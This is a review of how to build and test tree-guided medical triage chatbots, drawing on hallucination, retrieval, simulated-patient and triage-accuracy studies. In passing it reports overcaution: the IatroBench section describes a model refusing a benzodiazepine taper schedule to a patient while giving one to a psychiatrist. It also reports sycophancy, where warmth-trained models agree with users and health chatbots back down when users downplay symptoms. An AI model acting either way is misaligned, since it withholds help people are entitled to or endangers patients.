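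In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) asked six chatbots the same 62 cancer questions in Japanese. Two chatbots searched the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, two used Google results and two had no source. The website covered half of the questions. The researchers defined a hallucination as an invented name, a wrong statement or a claim without evidence that could cause medical harm.

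| Model and source | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cancer centre | 22 of 62 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, cancer centre | 30 of 62 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4, Google | 30 of 62 | 8 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 50 of 62 | 14 | 28% |
| GPT-4, no source | 62 of 62 | 23 | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, no source | 62 of 62 | 25 | 40% |

The published hallucination rates are lower for the chatbots that searched because the totals include unanswered questions. For example, GPT-4 with Google has a published rate of 13%, but 27% of the answers it gave contained a hallucination.

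GPT-4 with the cancer centre's website made no errors but declined to answer 40 of the 62 questions (65%). For 31 of them, declining was right because the website had no answer. The website had the answer to the other nine, and Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search or the way they indexed the site may have caused the failure. A tree-guided chatbot avoids this failure at a leaf because the controller already has the text.

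The best-controlled comparison is from August 2026. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer and gave them to five models, each with and without passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers without being told which were which. The share with hallucinations fell from 42% to 4% overall, and it fell for every model:

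| Model | Without the guideline | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |

The size of the drop in hallucinations depends on who counts them. In an earlier round, surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without the guideline, whereas the judge later found them in 36%. The surgeons couldn't provide a neutral check in the second round either, because they could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used the guideline. Rates from different studies therefore aren't comparable, but all five models showed a large drop with the same questions and the same judge, which is good evidence that providing a source helps.

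Vollmer and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, without a search, and the judge found no hallucinations. A model at a leaf of a decision tree is in a similar position. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) found that passages from two German guidelines on strokes and narrowed neck arteries reduced GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 28 to 13 out of 85. Across the four models they tested with retrieval, 40 of the 50 wrong answers occurred because the search failed to find the right material.

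Supplying the relevant facts also reduced hallucinations in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. A model checked the same 213 prescriptions with and without drug information, and it hallucinated on 42 without the information and 10 with it. Only one prescription led to a hallucination with the information but not without it.

Retrieval does not always help. In the Yale-led evaluation of medical RAG, it made GPT-4o's answers less factual. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a study in which retrieval made two of three models less accurate on questions about preventive antibiotics. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, health professionals did not rate Llama 3.1's instructions significantly higher when the model had the drug leaflets. A source seems to help most when it contains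 the answer and the model receives the right part of it.

### When the tree has no answer

Models often answer even when their source doesn't contain the information they need. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found this in every model it tested, and suggests that having any text at all may make a model more confident. Prompting the model to decline in such cases may not be enough. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this with small models, using passages in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. A tree for the wrong complaint could mislead a model in a similar way.

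Letting the program make this decision is safer. After reaching a leaf, it can compare each new message with a short list of follow-up questions for which clinicians have written answers. If none matches, the chatbot declines to answer. If the message mentions a new symptom, the program returns to the tree. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a similar rule in TeaBot, a chatbot that can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold.

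Declining to answer can also do harm. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't find a doctor to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give this patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies, but provided one in all five when the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist. The refusals did include warnings and ways to get an emergency prescription. Gringras designed the cases to create a conflict between caution and helpfulness, so they don't show how often such refusals happen in ordinary use.

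A refusal at a leaf should therefore still give the patient something to do. For the water tablets, the chatbot could reply, "I don't have guidance on that. Please don't take them before asking a pharmacist or doctor. You still need to see a doctor within a day." If the patient writes, "The surgery can't see me until Thursday," the chatbot needs to do more than decline, because the patient can't follow the original advice. The tree's writers can add an answer for this, such as where to get urgent care, to every leaf that has a deadline.

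### Unsupported, false and unsafe

Besides being unsupported by the leaf or false about the world, advice can be unsafe, meaning that following it could harm the patient. A message can have any one of these faults without the other two:

| Message | Supported by the leaf? | True? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full leaf, plus "Ankles often swell more towards the evening." | No | Yes | Yes |
| The full leaf, including "The surgery opens at 8", which nobody updated when it began opening at 7:30 | Yes | No | Yes |
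| "See a doctor within a day", without the instruction about the ambulance | Yes | Yes | No |

Comparing the message with the leaf reveals the remark about evenings but not the wrong opening time, because the leaf has the same error. Someone has to catch that error by keeping the tree up to date. The third message passes any test that checks only for false or unsupported statements, because the danger comes from what the model left out.

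Real answers show similar differences. In the hip-replacement study, GPT-4o recommended sleeping with a pillow between the legs. The doctors considered this outdated but rated the error mild. They rated another answer alarming because it recommended an X-ray after putting a dislocated hip back in place, when doctors need one beforehand to rule out a fracture. In the Japanese study, GPT-4 with Google recommended a particular mushroom as effective against cancer. If it got this from a website, the claim was supported by its source but still lacked good evidence.

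*MedRAGChecker* (2026) makes part of this distinction by scoring support, contradiction and errors in safety-critical claims separately. Omissions need their own score because, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), they accounted for more than 80% of severe errors in NOHARM, a test based on doctors' questions to specialists.

### Four ways to word a leaf

A designer can give the model more or less freedom. These are the main options, from strictest to loosest:

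| Option | What the patient receives | Cost in clarity | Cost in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The leaf, word for word | Little, if clinicians wrote it in plain language | High, because everyone gets the same words |
| Fixed text with a free introduction | "That sounds tiring, especially on the stairs," then the leaf | A slightly longer message | Low |
| Free wording checked against the leaf | A rewritten leaf, or the fixed text if the rewrite fails | Nobody can test the exact wording on patients first | Very low |
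| Free wording with citations | A rewritten leaf with references to the tree | References clutter the message | Low |

Fixed text has an advantage in clarity because developers can test it on patients and improve it before anyone relies on it. For two of Jones and colleagues' medicine guides, user-tested versions scored better for readability than GPT-4's versions. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude also wrote answers that were harder to read than doctors' answers, unless the prompt asked for empathy or the models reworded existing text. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) notes that older, rule-based programs for simplifying medical text mostly made grammatical errors, while language models mostly make factual ones. In triage advice, factual errors are clearly worse than grammatical ones.

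Fixed wording makes a chatbot less warm, but the loss may be smaller than it first appears. Participants in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024) disliked a therapy chatbot's preset replies. People who compared the diet chatbot's messages preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time. But in a seven-week trial with 81 people, those who got reworded messages didn't use the chatbot significantly more, eat significantly closer to their goals or feel significantly better than those who got fixed ones. The groups were small, and someone frightened by breathlessness may care more about warmth than someone counting calories.

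Fixed text with a free introduction seems the best choice for triage. The patient gets a personal reply and the model can't change the deadline, but its introduction could still undermine the deadline by starting with "This doesn't sound too serious." The risk is greater if the patient has written, "I'm sure it's just the heat," because the model may agree. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth made models more likely to go along with the user. The program can limit the introduction to one sentence and reject any that mentions a cause, a time or how serious the problem is. A clinic could also write 20 introductions and let the model choose one.

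The model can word the advice freely at leaves where a mistake would do little harm, such as general advice on self-care. Citations are the weakest protection, because they help someone find an error but don't prevent it. In the mouth-cancer study, scores for citing passages the model had actually received ranged from 51% to 89%. Citations are also more useful to a clinician reading the log than to a patient, who is unlikely to look up question 3 of a tree.

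### How far to trust an automatic check

The third option needs a check in both directions. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues have a model list the medical facts in each text and look for them in the other:

fact recall = (facts in the original that the new version keeps) / (facts in the original)

fact precision = (facts in the new version that the original supports) / (facts in the new version)

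The leaf in the running example contains four facts: see a doctor, do it within a day, call an ambulance for chest pain, and call one for breathlessness at rest. The friendly version keeps the first and third, so its recall is 2/4, or 50%. The friendly version also contains four facts: fluid is the probable cause, see a doctor, do it in the next day or so, and call an ambulance for chest pain. The leaf supports two of these, so the precision is also 50%. Because a leaf is so short, the program can require 100% on both measures.

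These checks raise many false alarms. Researchers who reviewed the flagged facts agreed that 73% of the "lost" facts were missing and 84% of the "added" facts were new. At a leaf, a false alarm only makes the message less warm, because the program can send the fixed text instead. Missed errors matter more. The check flagged a related fact in about 91% of the cases where the urologists had found a problem, but in only half of the few cases of false reassurance. It looks for medical facts and ignores expressions of sympathy, so it may miss a comforting phrase that makes the patient less likely to act.

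Other checkers agree fairly well with doctors. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5 and physicians agreed on 91.3% of 300 decisions about whether a source supported a claim. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and was more likely to reject a claim that needed one step of medical reasoning. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the checker's scores correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.696, where 1 is a perfect match. The clinicians' agreement with each other was also far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.64.

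An automatic checker may also become less reliable as the chatbot improves. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compared an automatic judge's hallucination scores with a clinician's. The correlation was 0.90 for the basic model but 0.80 with retrieval, perhaps because the remaining errors were subtler.

Overall similarity scores are unsuitable for checking the wording, because changing one word, such as "hypotension", barely affects them. GPT-4's version of the guide to amiodarone, a heart drug, scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original, but it was among the guides where the pharmacists found the most changes. They found none in the guide to levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, which scored 0.92.

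Omissions are the hardest errors to catch if the checker doesn't have a list of what the message must contain. In *IatroBench*, one automatic evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 replies, but a second, with a looser scoring guide, gave 477 of them (87%) a score of zero for omissions. Gringras argues that a better model using the same guide would miss the same kind of error. A leaf provides the list, so ordinary code can confirm that the rewritten message still contains "within a day", "chest pain", "breathless at rest" and "ambulance". A model then only has to judge whether the words around them have changed their meaning.

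## Testing the system before patients use it

Each step of a tree-guided chatbot has its own error rate, and developers need to know where errors start and how many reach the patient. They can find where errors start by testing each step alone with correct input. For example, a test of how well the chatbot interprets patients' answers should start from the right tree, so that a search error doesn't affect the result. Developers can then run whole conversations to see how many errors reach the patient.

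### A test plan in six stages

| Stage | What to measure | What to compare it with | Most dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Branches that match the guideline, counting missing ones | The current edition of the guideline | A red-flag question with its branches swapped |
| Rewriting | Facts kept, facts added, and top-1 accuracy of the search | A search with the patient's own words | An invented "denies chest pain" |
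| Search | Top-1 accuracy, and how often it returns "no tree" when none fits | A plain similarity search | A wrong tree that gives less urgent advice |
| Single answers | Confident errors and repeated questions, with red flags counted separately | Labels from two clinicians | A "yes" to a red flag recorded as a "no" |
| Whole conversations | Level of care, path through the tree, and share of patients who reach a leaf | The same model without the tree | A missed emergency |
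| Final wording | Facts from the leaf kept, and facts added | The leaf sent word for word | A lost instruction to call an ambulance |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of searches that put the right tree first. The order of the stages matters because an error in a tree makes every later result misleading. For example, a chatbot that follows a faulty tree can still score 100% if the answer key comes from the same tree.

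When testing whole conversations, it helps to write cases in groups that share an opening message but belong at different leaves of the tree. For example, four invented patients could all begin with "I get puffed on the stairs", but one became breathless suddenly, one has chest pain, one has swollen ankles and one has a cough. A model that guesses from the opening will get some of them wrong. Huang and colleagues built their tasks this way because they found that a mid-sized model could answer roughly 60–70% of cases correctly in MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, from the incomplete opening information alone.

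Developers need to score a chatbot's final advice separately from the steps leading to it. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinician-written cases, each with a list of topics to ask about and actions to take, such as ordering a test. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and asked about 89.9% of the required topics, but it completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases and met every requirement in 29.4%. In a tree-guided chatbot, a controller should prevent most such omissions, and developers can check whether it does by scoring the steps.

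### From separate error rates to a whole conversation

TriageMD's published rates show how errors add up. The system chose the right chart for 84.66% of opening statements, and 99.10% of its decisions about replies were acceptable. If a patient has to answer five questions, the chance of getting the right chart and no bad decision is:

0.8466 × 0.9910⁵ ≈ 0.81

About 19 patients in 100 would get the wrong chart, a misread answer or both. For brief replies such as "Nope", Liu and colleagues report a lower rate of 98.11%. Since people often type short answers to yes/no questions, this may be the more realistic figure:

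0.8466 × 0.9811⁵ ≈ 0.77

Most of the loss comes from the search for the right chart. If the system never misread an answer, the 81% would rise only to about 85%. The right chart was among the system's top three 95.29% of the time, and if the system chose the right chart that often, the result would be about 91%. A developer with these numbers should first improve how the system chooses a chart.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a patient who writes vaguely is harder to match to a tree and also harder to understand afterwards. But this matters little, because if the two rates are right, the share of patients with no errors must be between about 80% and 85%. It would be 1 − (0.1534 + 5 × 0.0090), or about 80%, if no patient had two errors, and about 85% if answers were misread only for patients who already had the wrong tree. A bigger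 assumption is that rates measured on text written by language models will hold for patients.

The 81% also doesn't account for faulty trees or badly worded advice, and it counts a patient who is stuck at a question as a success.

However, a wrong tree can still lead to the right level of care. If the patient in the running example got the swollen-ankles tree and it ended in "see a doctor within a day", the mistake would do no harm. So the test has to record both the path and the level of care, and separate under-triage from over-triage.

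Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to safety. Suppose two chatbots each advise 1,000 patients. Chatbot A is right for 900 and sends the other 100 to care that is too urgent. Chatbot B is right for 970, sends 25 to care that is too urgent and misses five emergencies. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio used earlier for illustration, A's errors do 100 units of harm and B's do 275 (25 + 5 × 50), nearly three times as much, even though B is more accurate.

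### How many cases a rare error needs

Suppose a chatbot goes through 300 emergency cases and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot with that rate would get through 300 cases without a miss about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if a test of *n* cases finds no failures, the upper limit with 95% confidence is roughly:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / *n*

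A developer needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%. One failure in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Only emergency cases show how often a chatbot misses emergencies. If one case in 20 is an emergency, a set of 300 contains 15, and a chatbot that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate as high as 18%. A test set that mirrors the clinic's ordinary patients therefore has too few emergencies, so the developer needs a second set made up entirely of emergencies, covering different conditions.

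The cases also have to differ from each other. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the patient in ten scenarios with three different chatbots, and ran each combination ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right level of care either every time or never. Those 300 conversations therefore provided little more information than 30 would have. A test set of 300 rewordings of ten heart attack cases would likewise contain far fewer than 300 distinct cases.

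### What happens when a case becomes a conversation

Testing each step separately can miss problems that appear only in conversation. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* with a method called CRAFT-MD. They gave four models 2,000 written cases, mostly from medical licensing questions, in two forms. The models read the whole case in one form and had to question a simulated patient in the other. Another language model played the patient, using the case description and instructions to answer in everyday language. A separate model graded the free-text diagnoses, and medical experts checked a sample of the conversations.

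GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% on written cases to 62.7% in conversation when it had four possible diagnoses to choose from, and from 48.6% to 26.4% when it had no choices. Johri and colleagues then condensed each conversation into a single paragraph and asked for a diagnosis again. With the four choices, accuracy rose only to 66.9%, so having information spread across a conversation seems to explain only a small part of the loss. Missing facts may explain some of the rest. Medical experts judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of a sample of conversations about skin diseases.

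Four later studies repeated the comparison with other cases and newer models. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* (Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used neurosurgery exam questions. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) varied how the simulated patients spoke. Fang and colleagues compared conversations with a written summary of each patient. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) used published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

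| Source | Cases | Models compared | Change in accuracy in conversation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johri and colleagues | 2,000 | 4 | −8 to −21 with answer choices |
| Sangwon and colleagues | 218 | GPT-4o | −28 with answer choices, −48 without |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 1,387 | 15 | −13 to −39 |
| Fang and colleagues | 333 | 5 reported | +13 to −46 |
| Ravenda and colleagues | 1,000 | 7 | −25 to −37 |

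Part of the fall may come from an unfair test, because a written case often includes scan results and examination findings that no patient could report. When Sangwon and colleagues let GPT-4o request these from a second program, its accuracy without answer choices rose from 30.3% to 61.8%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. But the models in *Hx2Dx* could also request every test result in the case, and they still lost at least 24.8 points.

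The gains in Fang and colleagues' study probably arose because models could order tests during a conversation, while the written summary gave only the patient's history and symptoms. GPT-5.4 could therefore learn more in conversation than from the summary. DeepSeek-v4-pro could also order tests, but it lost 34.5 points. It asked about 87.8% of the required topics, so asking too few questions can't fully explain the loss.

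In the experiment most relevant to decision trees, Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses and asked the other models to make their own. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% with its own questions to 48.0% with GLM's. GPT-6 Luna's rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, still far below the 83.9% it reached when it could read the whole case, which was the best result of any model. Better questions clearly help a model, and a good tree might provide them, although in this test they came from another model.

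Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. In *Hx2Dx*, conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were usually slightly longer than the successful ones. In *MedRoundsQA*, accuracy levelled off after six to 12 turns.

None of the models in these studies followed a decision tree. A tree-guided chatbot should lose less accuracy in conversation, because the tree determines what to ask. The developer can check this by running every case twice, once with the full description and once as a conversation. If the chatbot reaches the right leaf only from the full description, the problem is in the questions or in how it interprets the answers.

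### How far to trust a simulated patient

All five studies used simulated patients, as do most tests of medical chatbots, because simulation is faster. Johri and colleagues estimate that their method runs 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus about 16 hours of expert checking. People would need about 500 hours to play the patients and another 650 to evaluate the results.

The first weakness of synthetic tests is that cases a model writes from the trees tend to fit the trees, as TriageMD's opening statements probably did. Janiszewski and colleagues' system was 95% accurate on its publisher's cases but only 41% and 58% accurate on the two outside sets, although missing details explain part of the drop. People who have never seen the trees should therefore write the test cases, or the developer should use real messages with the personal details removed.

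A simulated patient can also be accurate without being realistic. Medical experts who checked CRAFT-MD's conversations found that the simulated patient almost never contradicted the case and gave relevant, complete answers 94% of the time. *ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restricted its simulated patient to a list of facts, and a second model found invented information only 1.2% of the time. These checks show that the simulated patients stick to the facts they are given, but a real patient may forget, misunderstand or leave out the most important symptom.

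Questions that the script doesn't cover are a particular problem for trees. In CRAFT-MD, the simulated patient answered them by saying the information wasn't available or by denying the symptom. *MedRoundsQA* counts "no" as the correct reply when a symptom is missing from the record. If the case doesn't mention fever, the simulated patient has no fever, and the tree moves to the next question. A real patient might have a fever, or might not know because they don't own a thermometer. Each test case therefore needs a written answer to every question in the tree, and some of those answers should be "I don't know".

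Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They took about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, on subjects that included general and mental health, and had models attempt the same tasks as the original users. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while models told to act as a user wrote between 309 and 2,102. Their messages also contained more personal information, far more positive feedback and, in most versions, fewer language errors. A model trained on real users' messages wrote 90 words and made about as many errors as the real users. The researchers conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic.

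Bean and colleagues had members of the British public and simulated patients consult the same chatbots about the same ten medical scenarios. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, while the human participants did so less than 44.2% of the time. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for the human participants.

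The simulated results also barely predicted which scenarios would give people trouble. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did only two to three points better at choosing the right level of care. Simulated and human results for naming conditions were unrelated. A developer who used the simulation to decide what to fix could easily have picked the wrong problem. The participants were imagining an illness, and one older model, GPT-4o, played all the patients, so the gap may be different with sick people and newer simulators.

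Other studies are more favourable to simulated patients. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), GPT-4o closely matched three physicians who played patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that simulated patients came close to patient actors in clinical content, though they expressed more negative emotion. But physicians and trained actors know which details matter, so matching them is weak evidence that a simulation resembles a patient who doesn't know which symptoms are warning signs.

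Ratings of realism don't settle the question either. In Fang and colleagues' study, thirty clinicians rated simulated conversations higher than reference ones based on real patient records, on measures including human-likeness. The ratings may reflect what clinicians expect more than what patients write. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that nobody has established what the standard of realism should be, and that people talk to a chatbot more directly than to a therapist.

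Mohamed and colleagues found that accuracy changed by no more than two points when a different model played the patient. This rules out a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show that the simulated patients are realistic, because all the simulators may be unrealistic in the same way.

Models often do the scoring as well. In *Hx2Dx*, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the patient, supplied the test results, graded the diagnoses and was also one of the seven models under test. It came fourth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but the same misunderstanding could affect every role without anyone noticing. How well a model grades depends on the task. CRAFT-MD's grader agreed with experts 93% of the time on whether two diagnoses were the same. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study of therapy conversations in which the best judge's ratings of the counsellor-client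 relationship correlated at only about 0.50 with those of human experts.

Tree-guided chatbots are easier to test because each case has a correct leaf. Ordinary code can check whether the chatbot reached it, so only the wording of the messages needs an LLM judge. Before relying on that judge, developers can test it as Mohamed and colleagues did. They adjusted their grading instructions on 100 conversations, froze them, and then compared the judge with the majority view of three physicians on 200 others. Their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the physicians on 88–90% of diagnoses.

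Simulated patients are most useful for finding faults, especially when the developer makes them difficult. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots, for hearing problems in South Africa, diabetes coaching in Kenya and a respiratory programme in India. The chatbots recognised emergencies but backed down when the user played down the symptoms. A tree-guided chatbot could fail in the same way if it lets patients correct earlier answers. If a patient reports chest pain, is told to call an ambulance and then writes, "It's probably nothing, I don't want to bother anyone," the chatbot should keep to its advice, because the patient hasn't corrected the report of chest pain.

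Testers can also easily give the same case to simulated patients who differ in only one respect. Mohamed and colleagues found that accuracy differed by seven to eight points between simulated patients with the lowest and highest levels of education, even though the medical facts were the same.

The developer has to test the chatbot with people to get a reliable error rate. After the simulations, the developer can ask volunteers who haven't seen the trees to act out cases, and then run the chatbot with real patients while a nurse checks each recommendation before the patient sees it.

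### Four fair comparisons

A result such as "81% correct" means little until the developer knows how the alternatives would have done. Four comparisons are especially useful:

| Alternative | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The same model without the tree | Whether the tree improves on what the model already knows |
| The same model with the guideline as text | Whether converting the guideline into a tree was worth the work |
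| A conventional symptom checker | Whether free conversation improves on a form with fixed questions |
| A nurse line | Whether patients would do better with the service they already have |

Published work covers the first two comparisons only in part. TriageMD's tests include neither. Janiszewski and colleagues made both, but their system read finished notes and did not question patients. Lee and colleagues made similar comparisons for their catheter-care chatbot but did not count correct leaves. Huang and colleagues gave models the text of the trees but had no version with a controller.

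No published study appears to compare a tree-guided language-model chatbot with a symptom checker or a nurse line on the same patients. This is a large gap, because a clinic deciding whether to buy such a chatbot is usually considering one of those as the alternative.

A fair comparison gives each alternative the same cases and the same chance to ask questions. The reference answers should come from clinicians who haven't seen the tree. Otherwise, the scoring favors the tree-guided chatbot and penalizes a nurse who sensibly departs from the tree. Sangwon and colleagues met the first requirement by having ten neurosurgery residents and GPT-4o question the same simulated patients, with the same test results available on request. Without answer choices, the residents were right 70.0% of the time and GPT-4o 28.3%, and the residents needed fewer questions. The test used only eight exam questions,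 so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the design would work equally well for triage nurses.

### Medical-device rules

In the United States, software can count as a medical device because of what its maker intends it to do. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, but only if it supports health professionals who can review the reasons for its recommendations. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. But the Food and Drug Administration's 2022 policy on device software and mobile apps lists some lower-risk products for which the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. One example is software that gives users a questionnaire about their symptoms and recommends a suitable type of health-care facility, which is very similar to what a triage tree does. It is less clear that the policy would cover a language model that words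 the questions and interprets the answers, or a tree whose leaves name treatments, so a developer should ask the agency before launch.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes no such exception for patient software. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation must assess the product before it goes on sale. A chatbot that could miss a heart attack is hard to place at the bottom of this scale. The European Commission proposed easing the classification rules in December 2025, so developers need to check the current text.

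The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. In the EU and the United States, a significant change to an approved device can require a new review. A developer who expects to edit the trees whenever a guideline changes should therefore agree with the reviewers beforehand which edits will need review.

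## What happened when medical chatbots gave advice

The best-known tests and trials of medical chatbots involve systems that don't follow a decision tree. They can't show how well a tree-guided chatbot would do, but they show which mistakes it would have to avoid. Most count bad advice rather than injuries. Bad advice injures someone only if a person with a dangerous condition asks the chatbot, gets a wrong answer and is harmed by following it. Tests that use written cases measure only how often the chatbot's answer is wrong.

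### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it recommended the right level of care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They do not mention retrieval or a decision tree.

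The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians set the right level of care for each vignette. Half of the vignettes had one right answer, and the rest had two neighbouring levels that were both acceptable.

ChatGPT Health answered every vignette under 16 conditions. These varied the patient's race (Black or white) and sex, whether someone had made a misleading remark, such as a friend calling the problem nothing serious, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as limited insurance. That made 960 responses, half of them to vignettes with one right answer:

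| Right level of care | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergency cases (51.6%), each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 64.8% of its responses to home-care cases, mostly by one level and never to an emergency department.

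The emergencies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma case, a man whose inhaler had failed to help after four uses, accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The model identified his slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. All five ketoacidosis misses came from the version with laboratory results, some of which the model treated as reassuring. The model missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta.

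Of the added conditions, only the misleading remarks had a significant effect, and only on vignettes with two acceptable answers, where they raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within the acceptable range. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. The under-triage rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

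ChatGPT Health has a banner for people in a suicidal crisis that links to a helpline, but the banner appeared inconsistently in the test. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the vignette included normal laboratory results. It appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

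### How much of the result came from the test

The 51.6% figure comes from four vignettes. In the peer reviews published with *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer objected that the 16 conditions barely changed the answers, so the 960 tests were not really separate. Another argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that ChatGPT Health accepts such questions at any hour and that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referrals.

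An OpenAI spokesperson said the test didn't reflect typical use because the company designed the chatbot for people to ask follow-up questions and add context, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. The test prompt required a single letter from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the forced choice as a limitation, but they also argue that the chatbot is unlikely to do better in practice because real users would give less complete information than the vignettes contained.

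Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about format. They gave the original 60 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as single messages with no retrieved guideline or tree. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and converted all the free-text answers into letters:

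| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The models can therefore miss a sixth or half of the emergencies, depending on the format. The free-text answers were less alarming than a 50% miss rate sounds. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale had no level between "24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the judges often put this advice in the less urgent category. Overall, 60%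 of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

The right answer for the asthma case is also disputed. The original three physicians agreed closely, but the physician who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the man clearly needed an emergency department. Asthma accounts for most of the misses in the original test, so this disagreement greatly affects the headline figure.

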